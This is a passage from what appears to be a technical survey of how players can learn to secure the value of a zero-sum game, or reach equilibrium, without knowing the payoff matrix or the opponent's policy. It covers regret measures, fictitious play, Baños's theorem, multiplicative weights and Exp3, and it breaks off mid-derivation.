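# Learning equilibria in games when the payoffs and the opponent's policy are unknown

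## What the player knows and what counts as success

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. If each player has a finite list of actions, a table called the payoff matrix describes the whole game. One player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the amount the row player wins from the column player. Classical game theory explains how to play when both players know the payoff matrix.

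Two players repeatedly play the same game, and neither knows the payoff matrix or the other's policy (the rule it uses to pick actions). Mathematicians want to know how much worse such a player must do than one who knew the matrix from the start, and whether two such players end up at the strategies that informed players would have chosen.

Real competitors are often in roughly this position. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) describes two firms that bid for the same clients every week. One can cut its prices, and the other can offer a better warranty. At the end of the week, each knows what the other did and how the market responded, but neither can predict the result of a given pair of offers. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives the example of intrusion detection, where an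 attacker tries to get into a computer system and a defender tries to stop the attack. At the outset, neither knows how likely detection is for each pairing of attack and defence.

### If the matrix were known

The learner is the row player and the opponent is the column player. The matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and $A_{ij}$ is the learner's expected reward when it plays row $i$ and the opponent plays column $j$.

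A toy version of the intrusion problem has two servers. The defender (the learner) guards one of them, the attacker goes for one of them, and the defender earns 1 for catching the attacker and 0 otherwise. A defender at the wrong server catches nobody. At the right one it succeeds with probability 2/3 on server 1 and only 1/3 on server 2, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

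The learner has to randomise, because if its choice is predictable, the attacker goes to the other server and the learner earns nothing. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. If the learner guards server 1 with probability $p$, it earns $2p/3$ on average against column 1 and $(1-p)/3$ against column 2. Both equal 2/9 at $p = 1/3$, and moving $p$ in either direction lowers one of them, so 2/9 is the most the learner can guarantee. The learner achieves this by guarding server 2 two thirds of the time, even though it is worse at catching attackers there, because the attacker would go there if it were guarded less. The attacker can likewise hold the learner to an average of 2/9 by attacking server 1 a third of the time, whatever the learner does.

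That the two guarantees meet is no accident of this matrix. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that for every payoff matrix

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x x^\top A y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over the two players' mixed strategies and $x^\top A y$ is the learner's expected reward. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number, written $v$, is the value of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone; here it is $(1/3, 2/3)$ for both players. An equilibrium is pure if each strategy is a single action, and the server game has no pure one. Other games can have several equilibria, but in a zero-sum game they all give the same value.

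Finding an equilibrium of a known matrix is a routine computation. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, writes the learner's problem as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The learner chooses a distribution $x$ and a number $u$ to maximise $u$, provided that $x$ earns at least $u$ against every column. For the servers, the constraints are $2x_1/3 \ge u$ and $x_2/3 \ge u$. The opponent's problem is the dual program, which has the same optimal value. When George Dantzig explained linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem.

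A player who doesn't know $A$ cannot solve this program, because each constraint uses a column of $A$. Guessing the entries is risky. A defender who believes that it catches half the attackers at either server will solve the program for $\mathrm{diag}(1/2, 1/2)$, get the strategy $(1/2, 1/2)$ and expect to earn 1/4. Against an attacker who always goes for server 2, it actually earns 1/6, which is less than the 2/9 it could have guaranteed. The learner can instead estimate the entries from past rounds. The accuracy of those estimates depends on what the learner observes and on how the opponent plays.

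### What the learner sees

In each round $t$ of $T$, the learner chooses a mixed strategy $x_t$ based on what it has seen so far, the opponent chooses $y_t$, and each draws an action from its own distribution. The learner then receives a noisy reward whose mean is the entry of $A$ for those two actions. Results that hold "against any opponent" cover even very well-informed opponents. In *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), the opponent may know $A$, the whole history and even $x_t$, everything except the action the learner will draw.

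The learner never sees $y_t$. At most it sees the one action sampled from $y_t$, which is weak evidence because an attack on server 2 today is compatible with nearly every policy the attacker might have. The learner also cannot rely on collecting more samples from $y_t$, because the opponent can change it every round.

Researchers work with three levels of feedback after a round:

- With reward-only feedback the learner sees its own noisy reward and nothing else. The defender knows whether it caught someone.
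- With reward-and-action feedback it also sees the opponent's action, say because the logs show the next morning which server the attacker tried. That makes each round one noisy look at a known entry of $A$.
- With payoff-vector feedback it sees what each of its own actions would have earned, including the ones it did not take.

Many papers call both of the first two kinds of feedback "bandit feedback". In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that earlier work rarely addressed the difference, and they named the two versions "uninformed" and "informed". Suppose the defender sees only its rewards and catches someone on 2/9 of the days it guards server 1. It might catch 2/3 of the attackers who come there, with the attacker coming 1/3 of the time, or catch 1/3 of them, with the attacker coming 2/3 of the time. The rewards fit both cases because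 they reflect only the product of the payoff (the catch rate) and the attacker's policy (how often it comes). The defender can separate them only by seeing the attacker's actions. Zhang shows that seeing the opponent's actions also changes how slowly a learner's losses can grow against an arbitrary opponent.

Which model fits depends on the application. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, point to companies that can look up a competitor's price and to bidders who see the winning bid in an advertising auction. By contrast, Maiti and colleagues describe a ride-sharing firm that can observe how the market turned out, but not exactly how its rival matched riders with drivers that day.

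Payoff-vector feedback is the idealised case and has the longest theory behind it. It is a demanding assumption, since the defender would have to learn how it would have fared at the server it did not defend. Even so, it does not reveal the payoff matrix. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) studies a version in which the learner sees the vector $Ay_t$, its average reward for every row against the opponent's current mixed strategy, but cannot work back to $y_t$ without $A$. Some results assume more feedback, such as what Maiti and colleagues call full information, where the learner sees a noisy copy of the entire matrix and the opponent's action every round.

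Papers in this literature define "uncoupled" differently. In *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), a learning rule is uncoupled if a player's strategy depends on its own payoff function and the history of play but not on the other players' payoffs, and "completely uncoupled" if it depends only on the player's own past actions and the payoffs it received. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) uses plain "uncoupled" for something close to the stricter notion, in which the two players do not communicate and neither observes the other's actions. A theorem about uncoupled learning may therefore not apply to a player who can observe its opponent's actions, depending on which definition the paper uses.

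### The opponent decides what there is to learn

If the opponent has only one column, the game reduces to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among actions ("arms") with unknown average rewards. Each time the player tries an arm it is unsure about, it gives up a chance to pull the one that looks best. But it can always estimate an arm's average reward accurately by pulling that arm enough times.

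With two or more columns the learner loses that power, because it chooses only the row. Maiti and colleagues observe that if the opponent never plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the learner sees no entries in the rock column, however it explores. But the learner can then beat this opponent by playing rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds, which earns an average of 1/3 per round against both paper and scissors, where the value of the game is 0. An opponent that hides part of the matrix may therefore do worse, but the learner does not know which missing entries matter.

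A two-by-two game from O'Donoghue and colleagues makes the danger concrete. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} r & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $r$ is either 1 or −1 and only the opponent knows which. If $r = 1$, the learner should always play row 1 and the value is 0. If $r = -1$, it should mix the rows equally, and the value is −1/2. Let $r$ be 1 and let the opponent play column 2 for ever, which is its equilibrium strategy. The learner then sees only zeros and minus ones, and no amount of play tells it anything about $r$. A learner that keeps hedging against the bad case keeps playing row 2 now and then, and loses 1 each time. In a bandit problem an expensive mistake at least buys information about the arm that caused it. Here the learner can make the same mistake indefinitely and be no wiser about the entry that led to it.

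A less extreme opponent may play some columns a thousand times as often as others, so the learner's payoff estimates are much more accurate for some columns than for others. Zhang identifies this as the main difficulty in games larger than two by two.

### Earning the value

Since the opponent may be anyone, the learner cannot reasonably hope for the largest entry in the matrix. A sensible target is the value, which a player with full knowledge of $A$ could have secured on average against everybody. Nash regret is the expected shortfall from that target,

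$$\text{Nash regret} = T v - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. A learner succeeds if its Nash regret grows more slowly than $T$, for then the average shortfall per round goes to zero. A defender who guards the servers with equal probability for ever does not succeed: against an attacker fixed on server 2 it falls short by $2/9 - 1/6 = 1/18$ each round, so its regret is $T/18$. Nash regret can also be negative, when a weak opponent lets the learner earn more than the value.

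The older measure, which comes from the theory of repeated decisions in general, is external regret: the reward that the best single action in hindsight would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus the reward obtained. It is never smaller than Nash regret, and the proof takes one line. Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium strategy of the learner. Then

$$T v \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x^{*\top} A y_t \;\le\; \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A y_t)_i .$$

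The first inequality holds because $x^*$ earns at least $v$ against every strategy, and the second because a mixture of rows cannot earn more than its best row. Subtracting the learner's expected reward from both ends leaves Nash regret on the left and external regret on the right, so any algorithm with small external regret also has small Nash regret. If the opponent reacts to the learner's random draws, the same argument holds with expectations taken throughout.

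Low Nash regret does not imply low external regret. Suppose the attacker always goes for server 1 and the defender always plays its equilibrium strategy. The defender earns 2/9 per round, so its Nash regret is zero. Always guarding server 1 would have earned 2/3 per round, so the defender's external regret over $T$ rounds is $4T/9$.

There is some disagreement about whether a player should care about Nash regret or external regret. Maiti and colleagues argue for Nash regret. They show that in rock-paper-scissors, for any learner whose external regret is small enough, there is an opponent that forces external regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on the learner while losing to it at a constant rate. No self-interested opponent would do that. They add that "the best action in hindsight" is a strange baseline when the opponent would have reacted to a different action. Both points are fair, but Nash regret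 does not penalize a learner for missing a chance to triple its earnings, as the attacker stuck on server 1 does.

Ito and colleagues use an even weaker benchmark, the best payoff a player can guarantee without randomising. They call the shortfall from it pure-strategy maximin regret, which equals Nash regret when the game has a pure equilibrium. In the server game the benchmark is 0, because the defender might earn 0 whichever row they play, so a defender who never catches anyone meets it.

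### Reaching an equilibrium

The second kind of success is for the two players' joint play to converge to an equilibrium. Nash regret doesn't measure this because it evaluates only one learner. In the example just given, the defender makes no mistakes while the attacker plays very badly. Convergence results usually assume self-play, in which both players follow prescribed learning algorithms. Sometimes one learner controls both players, as in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026).

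The standard measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x, y) = \max_i (A y)_i - \min_j (x^\top A)_j ,$$

the most the learner could earn against $y$ minus the least that $x$ could earn against any column. Adding and subtracting the current payoff $x^\top A y$ shows that this is the sum of what the two players could each gain by deviating alone. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and if it is at most $\varepsilon$ then neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$.

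When both players in the server example play uniformly, the defender earns 1/4. The defender could earn 1/3 by switching to server 1, a gain of 1/12. The attacker could cut the defender's payoff to 1/6 by switching to server 2, also a gain of 1/12. The gap is the sum of these gains, 1/6. It also equals the sum of the two strategies' shortfalls from the value, 2/9. The defender's strategy guarantees 1/18 less than the value, and the attacker's concedes up to 1/9 more. A small gap therefore means that each strategy on its own nearly secures the value against any opponent.

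Researchers measure the gap at several different kinds of strategy, which are easy to confuse. The oldest is average play, the average of the strategies a player has used over all rounds so far. It is appealing because the gap of two players' average play is the sum of their regrets divided by $T$, so their average play approaches equilibrium whenever both have low external regret.

But the players may never play their average strategies. Suppose the defender guards server 1, then server 2, then server 2, and repeats, while the attacker visits the servers in the same rotation. After every third round both averages are exactly $(1/3, 2/3)$ and the gap of average play is zero. In each single round, however, both players use a pure strategy, and the gap at those strategies is 2/3 when the attacker goes for server 1 and 1/3 otherwise. Either player could exploit the other in any round. The rotation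 is contrived, but Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that many standard algorithms do cycle, or behave chaotically, while their averages converge.

Last-iterate convergence requires the gap of the current round's strategies, $\mathrm{Gap}(x_t, y_t)$, to go to zero. There are two common reasons to want it. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) points out that players whose losses count while they learn need a guarantee on their current play. Fiegel and colleagues note that averaging strategies takes little computation when they are stored as tables of probabilities, but that nobody is sure how to average strategies stored in neural networks. They also distinguish last-iterate convergence from what they call output convergence, which allows an algorithm to play badly while exploring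 as long as it can output a good pair of strategies at any time.

Hait and colleagues define two notions in between. Best-iterate convergence means that the smallest gap seen so far goes to zero, but it doesn't identify the round with that gap. Random-iterate convergence means that the average of the per-round gaps goes to zero, so a round picked at random is probably a good one, though bad rounds may keep occurring. The rotating players achieve neither, since their smallest gap stays at 1/3 and their average gap at 4/9. The total of the per-round gaps, called the cumulative duality gap, is also the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets. Dynamic regret compares a player with the best response to the opponent's strategy in each round, instead of with one fixed action. Against a hostile opponent, no algorithm can guarantee that dynamic regret grows more slowly than $T$, so this measure is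 useful only in self-play.

Cai and colleagues also require the guarantee to hold at every round without advance knowledge of $T$. Otherwise, two players could run any low-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds, remaining exploitable throughout, and still meet the guarantee by playing their average strategies once, in round $T$.

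## 1951 to 2002: securing the value of a game without knowing it

### Best responses to the past

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, the oldest learning rule for repeated games. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays the action that earns the most against that strategy. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012), a survey by Arora, Hazan and Kale, explains that in the simplest version the player assumes the opponent draws actions from a distribution that never changes. That assumption is false when both players are learning, but Julia Robinson proved the same year that the frequencies still approach equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

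In the server game, a defender using fictitious play guards server 1 whenever more than a third of past attacks went there, and an attacker using it attacks server 2 whenever the defender has spent more than a third of past rounds at server 1. Suppose both start at server 1 and don't switch when there is a tie. The defender then guards server 1 in rounds 1 to 4 and server 2 in rounds 5 to 19. The attacker attacks server 2 in rounds 2 to 13 and server 1 in rounds 14 to 23. The runs tend to lengthen because, as the history grows, it takes more rounds to move the frequencies back across the threshold. By Robinson's theorem, both players' frequencies still converge to one third at server 1 and two thirds at server 2.

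In fictitious play, the player needs the payoff matrix to find the best action against the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and it must see each of those actions to compute the frequencies.

Even a player with all this information can do badly, because the rule is deterministic. An attacker who knows that the defender uses fictitious play can compute which server the defender will guard next and attack the other one. The defender guards server 1 when more than a third of past attacks were there, and server 2 when fewer were, so the attacker's frequencies converge to the equilibrium strategy $(1/3, 2/3)$. Yet the defender never catches anyone, while guarding server 1 every day would have earned about $1/3 \times 2/3 = 2/9$ per round. So both the Nash regret and the external regret of the defender grow like $2T/9$.

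### Hannan and Blackwell

In 1957 James Hannan showed that a player can avoid this trap by randomising. The player still adds up what each row would have earned so far, but adds a random amount to each total before choosing the row with the largest. Random amounts of order $\sqrt{T}$ make the next choice hard to predict when the totals are close, and rarely lead the player to choose a row that is far behind. The player's average reward then approaches that of the best single row in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists now call a player Hannan-consistent if its external regret per round goes to zero with probability 1.

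David Blackwell had proved the same guarantee a year earlier by a more general method. He studied games in which each round pays the player a vector of numbers. A player can approach a set of vectors if it can make its average payoff vector converge to that set against every opponent. Blackwell proved that a player can approach a closed convex set if, for every mixed strategy $y$ of the opponent, the player has a mixed strategy $x$ whose expected payoff vector against $y$ lies in the set. Here $x$ may depend on $y$, even though the player does not know $y$ when it plays.

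To apply this to regret, let coordinate $i$ of the vector be what row $i$ would have earned this round minus what the player earned. The average vector lists the player's average regret against each row, and the target set consists of the vectors with no positive coordinate. A player who knew $y$ could play a best response, which no row can beat, so Blackwell's condition holds.

The player doesn't know $y$ but knows its current average vector. It finds the nearest point of the target set and chooses a mixed strategy whose expected payoff vector, for every $y$, lies on the far side of the plane that separates that point from the average. The average vector's distance to the set then shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$. Regret matching, which later became the standard method for solving poker, is a special case of this method.

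### Learning from one's own rewards

Subert (1967), in *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, observed that Hannan and Blackwell both assumed the player knows the whole game and sees the opponent's action after every round. He wanted a rule for a player that knows only its own list of actions and sees only its own random payoffs (reward-only feedback).

Subert's rule has the player learn in some rounds and use what it has learned in the others. In round $t$, the player runs a test with probability $p_t$, which goes to zero over time. To test, it picks one of its $n$ rows uniformly at random and credits that row with the reward it receives, multiplied by $n/p_t$. In the remaining rounds, it plays the row with the highest total credit. The player tests row $i$ with probability $p_t/n$, so the multiplication makes the row's expected credit equal to what it would have earned that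 round.

Subert illustrated his rule with two games in which each side has two actions. In one game the player should always use the same action, and in the other the best action depends on how often the opponent uses each of its own. The player cannot tell which game it is in, but with Subert's rule it does as well in the long run as if it knew both the game and the opponent's frequencies.

The rule works against an opponent who fixes the whole sequence of its actions in advance, which Subert called Nature, but it fails against one who observes earlier rounds and adapts. An attacker who has watched the test rounds knows which server has the higher credit and attacks the other one. The defender then catches the attacker only in test rounds, which become increasingly rare.

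Alfredo Baños solved the harder problem in 1968. He used the term "pseudo-game" for a game in which at least one player lacks complete information. In his model the learner knows only how many actions it has, while the opponent knows the payoffs and sees the learner's past play. The opponent may have infinitely many actions, and the payoffs may be random, provided that their second moments have a common bound. Baños constructed rules for the learner which ensure that, against every opponent,

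$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T r_t \;\ge\; v \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

In the long run, the learner gets a payoff as good as the value $v$ that it could have secured with full knowledge of the game.

Baños's rules hold the learner's mixed strategy constant over blocks of rounds. Block $k$ lasts about $k^\alpha$ rounds, for some $\alpha > 1$. He found that $\alpha = (n+2)/n$ is a good choice, which for two actions ($n = 2$) gives blocks of 1, 4, 9, 16, ... rounds.

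A learner can judge a strategy from rewards alone if it keeps the strategy fixed. If it plays $x$ throughout a long block, its average reward will be at least what $x$ guarantees against the worst column, up to noise. A low average is therefore good evidence that $x$ is a poor strategy, but a high average is only weak evidence that $x$ is good, because the opponent may have played badly.

A learner can exploit this one-sided evidence with a simple rule. It lists a fine grid of mixed strategies and records the worst block average each has had, counting untried strategies as perfect. In each block it plays the strategy with the best record. Grid strategies near equilibrium never have a block average much below $v$, apart from noise, so any strategy that earns clearly less than $v$ in some block ranks below them and is never played again. Whatever the opponent does, the number of such bad blocks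 cannot exceed the number of strategies in the grid. The learner can refine the grid over time to close the remaining gap to $v$.

This method is slow. To guarantee a result within $\varepsilon$ of the value, the grid needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ strategies, and each block needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for the noise to average out. If every strategy in the grid leads to one bad block, the average shortfall after $T$ rounds is roughly $T^{-1/(n+2)}$. With ten rows, halving the shortfall takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

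Nimrod Megiddo proved a similar theorem in *On repeated games with incomplete information played by non-Bayesian players* (1980). "Non-Bayesian" means that the learner doesn't begin with a probability distribution over the games it might be playing. Again, the learner may know only the number of its actions, and it secures the value in the limit with probability 1.

Both theorems are asymptotic, so neither bounds what a learner will have earned after a thousand rounds. Baños looked for a rate of convergence for the average, but the strategies are so slow that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, called them "extremely inefficient".

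The theorems also concern one learner's earnings, and don't imply that two such learners would reach an equilibrium. *Learning Algorithms for Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (1981) shows that two learners can do so in games with pure equilibria. Each player adjusts its probabilities after every round using only the random reward, and the two converge to optimal pure strategies with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The server game has no optimal pure strategies, so the result doesn't cover it.

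### Multiplicative weights

Guarantees that hold after any finite number of rounds came from computer science, where Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had studied how to combine the predictions of many experts. Freund and Schapire applied this method to repeated games in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) and published a fuller analysis in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

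The method assumes payoff-vector feedback. After round $t$ the learner sees a vector $g_t$ whose entry $g_{t,i}$ is what row $i$ would have earned, for instance $g_t = A y_t$. It starts with equal probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the row's reward:

$$x_{t+1,i} = \frac{x_{t,i}\, e^{\eta g_{t,i}}}{\sum_k x_{t,k}\, e^{\eta g_{t,k}}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the learner reacts. If $\eta$ is very large, the learner nearly always plays the row with the highest total, which makes it as predictable as fictitious play. If $\eta$ is very small, it hardly learns.

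The analysis tracks how far the learner's strategy is from some fixed strategy $x$. The right measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(x, x_t) = \sum_i x_i \ln (x_i / x_{t,i})$, which is zero when the two strategies are equal and positive otherwise. Substituting the update gives

$$D(x, x_t) - D(x, x_{t+1}) = \eta\, x^\top g_t - \ln \sum_k x_{t,k}\, e^{\eta g_{t,k}}.$$

If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the logarithm on the right is at most $\eta\, x_t^\top g_t + \eta^2/2$. So in any round in which $x$ would have earned a good deal more than the learner did, the learner's strategy moves towards $x$. That cannot go on for long, because the distance is at most $\ln n$ at the start and can't fall below zero. Adding up all $T$ rounds gives

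$$\sum_{t=1}^T \left(x^\top g_t - x_t^\top g_t\right) \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

With $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln n / T}$, the right side equals $\sqrt{2 T \ln n}$. The proof makes no assumption about where the vectors $g_t$ come from, so the bound holds against any opponent. Increasing the number of rows from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only about 1.7.

### From low regret to equilibrium

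When both players have low external regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average strategies over $T$ rounds. The learner's external regret is

$$R_1 = \max_i \sum_t (A y_t)_i - \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t .$$

The opponent wants the learner's reward to be small, so its external regret is

$$R_2 = \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t - \min_j \sum_t (x_t^\top A)_j .$$

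In the sum $R = R_1 + R_2$ the rewards actually earned cancel. What is left is $T \max_i (A\bar y)_i - T \min_j (\bar x^\top A)_j$, which is $T$ times the duality gap of $(\bar x, \bar y)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y) = \frac{R}{T},$$

and if the players only know that their regrets sum to at most $R$, the gap is at most $R/T$.

When both players use multiplicative weights on an $n$ by $n$ game with payoffs between 0 and 1, each has regret at most $\sqrt{2T \ln n}$, and the gap is at most $2\sqrt{2 \ln n / T}$. For the server game, this bound is below 0.024 after 10,000 rounds. A player who knows the matrix can therefore solve the game approximately by simulating both players, without a linear program.

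The same calculation proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. By definition, $\max_i (A \bar y)_i$ is at least $\min_y \max_x x^\top A y$, and $\min_j (\bar x^\top A)_j$ is at most $\max_x \min_y x^\top A y$. The difference between von Neumann's two quantities is therefore at most $R/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. It can't be negative, because a player never does worse by choosing second, so the two are equal. Freund and Schapire pointed out how simple this proof is.

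### Exp3

A player with reward-only feedback cannot use multiplicative weights directly, because the update requires every entry of $g_t$ and the player sees only one. Auer and colleagues solved this in 1995 by estimating the missing entries. They named the algorithm Exp3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation".

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that is now standard. The learner keeps a weight $w_i$ for each row, starting at 1, and chooses a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In each round it does the following:

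1. It computes the probabilities $x_i = (1-\gamma)\, w_i / \sum_k w_k + \gamma/n$ and draws a row from them.
2. It receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. It sets the estimate $\hat g_i = r/x_i$ for the row it played and $\hat g_i = 0$ for every other row.
4. It multiplies each weight $w_i$ by $\exp(\gamma \hat g_i / n)$.

Dividing by the probability is called importance weighting. Subert had used it for his test rounds, and Exp3 applies it in every round. Suppose row $i$ would earn $g_i$ on average this round. The learner plays row $i$ with probability $x_i$ and, when it does, records $g_i/x_i$ on average for that row. When it plays another row, it records zero for row $i$. The expected estimate is $x_i \cdot g_i/x_i = g_i$, which is correct for every row, including the ones the learner did not play.

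The defender in the server game can run Exp3 with $\gamma = 0.2$. Both weights start at 1, so it guards each server with probability 0.5. Suppose it guards server 1 and catches an attacker. The reward is 1 and the estimates are $1/0.5 = 2$ for server 1 and 0 for server 2. The weight of server 1 becomes $e^{0.2 \times 2/2} = e^{0.2} \approx 1.221$, and the probability of guarding server 1 becomes

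$$0.8 \times \frac{1.221}{1.221 + 1} + 0.1 \approx 0.540.$$

Suppose the defender guards server 2 the next day, which it does with probability 0.460, and again catches an attacker. The estimate for server 2 is $1/0.460 \approx 2.17$, so its weight becomes $e^{0.217} \approx 1.243$. This slightly exceeds the weight of server 1, so the probability of guarding server 1 falls to 0.497. The success at server 2 counts for more than the one at server 1 because the defender was less likely to guard server 2. The weights do not change on days when the defender catches nobody.

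The defender doesn't need to know the catch rates or the attacker's policy for this calculation. The defender's rewards reveal only their product, $A y_t$, but that is enough for external regret because it determines how much each row earns. The defender also doesn't need to know how many servers the attacker can choose from, and the number of columns $m$ does not appear in the bound.

Auer and colleagues prove that if $\gamma$ is tuned to $T$, the expected external regret of Exp3 is at most $2.63\sqrt{nT \ln n}$. Their proof follows the one for multiplicative weights, with estimates in place of true rewards and a step size of $\gamma/n$. Three costs add up:

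- The learner spends a fraction $\gamma$ of its rounds on uniformly random rows, which costs at most $\gamma T$.
- The initial distance of at most $\ln n$, divided by the step size, costs $n \ln n/\gamma$.
- The error term, which was $\eta^2/2$ per round for multiplicative weights, is larger because the estimates can be as large as $n/\gamma$. It adds up to at most $(e-2)\gamma T$.

The total is $(e-1)\gamma T + n \ln n / \gamma$, and choosing $\gamma$ to minimise it gives the bound.

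The 1995 paper had only a bound of order $T^{2/3}(n \ln n)^{1/3}$ because of how it handled the error term. Its analysis treats every estimate passed to multiplicative weights as if it might be as large as $n/\gamma$ at any time. The 2002 proof uses the fact that a very large estimate arises only when the learner plays a very unlikely row. The error depends on the squared estimates weighted by the learner's probabilities, $\sum_i x_i \hat g_i^2$, and the expected value of this sum is at most $n$.

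To tune $\gamma$, the learner needs to know $T$ or an upper bound on the total reward of the best row. If it has neither, it can start with a small guess of that total, run Exp3 until its estimates come close to the guess, and restart with a larger one. This changes the bound only by a constant factor.

Auer and colleagues applied their algorithm to unknown games in both papers. Nash regret is never larger than external regret, so a learner who runs Exp3 on any game with payoffs between 0 and 1 earns, on average, at least the value of the game minus $2.63\sqrt{n \ln n / T}$ per round. In the server game, the regret bound is about 310 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.031 per round. The defender therefore earns at least $0.222 - 0.031 = 0.191$ per round on average, and at least 0.219 over a million rounds.

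Auer and colleagues admitted in 1995 that their definition of regret is "a bit strange" when the opponent reacts to the learner's past actions. This doesn't matter for securing the value, because the equilibrium strategy earns at least $v$ against whatever the opponent played.

The learner needs slightly more prior information than in the theorems of Baños and Megiddo. It has to know a range that contains all the payoffs, as Conitzer and Sandholm mention in *BL-WoLF* (2003), a paper on learning zero-sum games from a known family. If the payoffs lie between $a$ and $b$, the learner rescales them, and the bound is multiplied by $b - a$. In return for knowing the range, the learner gets a guarantee for every finite $T$ and an algorithm that takes only a few operations per row in each round.

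If both players run Exp3, the argument about average play nearly applies, but it needs their actual regrets to be small, not just their expected regrets. Auer and colleagues also gave a modified algorithm whose external regret is at most of order $\sqrt{nT \ln(nT/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and noted that slight extensions yield a Hannan-consistent player for unknown games with any number of players. When both players in a zero-sum game run the modified algorithm, the duality gap of their average play shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. They reach an approximate equilibrium although neither ever sees the other's actions or learns the payoff matrix.

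### Why the square root is unavoidable

No algorithm can guarantee external regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ against every opponent. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the opponent tosses a fair coin every round, the learner's expected payoff is zero however it plays. But over $T$ rounds, the opponent's counts of heads and tails will differ by about $0.8\sqrt{T}$ on average. Always playing the more frequent side would have won that difference, so the learner's expected external regret is about $0.8\sqrt{T}$. Knowing the payoff matrix and seeing every action wouldn't help, because the learner cannot predict a fair coin.

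Some of this regret looks like an artefact, since it counts luck that nobody could have foreseen. Comparing the learner with the row that has the highest expected reward removes the luck, but the regret can still be of order $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the opponent's coin lands heads with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ or $1/2 - \varepsilon$, and the learner doesn't know which. The better row earns $2\varepsilon$ per round on average. It takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses to tell the two coins apart, so if $\varepsilon$ is around $1/\sqrt{T}$, the learner will still be unsure at the end of the game, and its regret will be of order $\varepsilon T = \sqrt{T}$.

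With reward-only feedback, the number of rows matters too. If one of $n$ rows is better than the others by $\varepsilon$, the learner has to try each row about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times to find it, which takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Setting this equal to $T$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{n/T}$ and regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$. Auer and colleagues proved this lower bound for every algorithm and every $T$, so Exp3's regret is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ of the best possible. Later algorithms removed that factor, including Tsallis-INF, for which Ito and colleagues state a regret bound of $8\sqrt{nT} + 2$ when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

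The lower bound is consistent with a classic result of Lai and Robbins, who showed that regret in a bandit problem with fixed reward distributions need only grow like $\ln T$. Lai and Robbins fix the distributions first and then let $T$ grow, so the learner eventually has enough data to tell the arms apart. In the lower bound, the distributions are chosen after $T$, with the arms just too close to tell apart in $T$ rounds.

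The learner does not fall short of the game's value of 0 in either version of matching pennies, and can even win against the opponent with the biased coin. These examples therefore limit how small external regret can be, but they do not settle how small Nash regret can be.

### Cycling, and the actions nobody used

The results for multiplicative weights and Exp3 concern the players' averages, and say nothing good about what they are playing in any given round. In the server game it is possible to show that two players who use multiplicative weights never get closer to equilibrium at all. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the equilibrium strategies, and let both players use payoff-vector feedback and the same step size. The logarithm in the formula for the change in distance is at least $\eta\, x_t^\top A y_t$, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the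 exponents. For the learner this gives

$$D(x^*, x_{t+1}) - D(x^*, x_t) \ge \eta \left(x_t^\top A y_t - x^{*\top} A y_t\right),$$

and for the opponent, in the same way,

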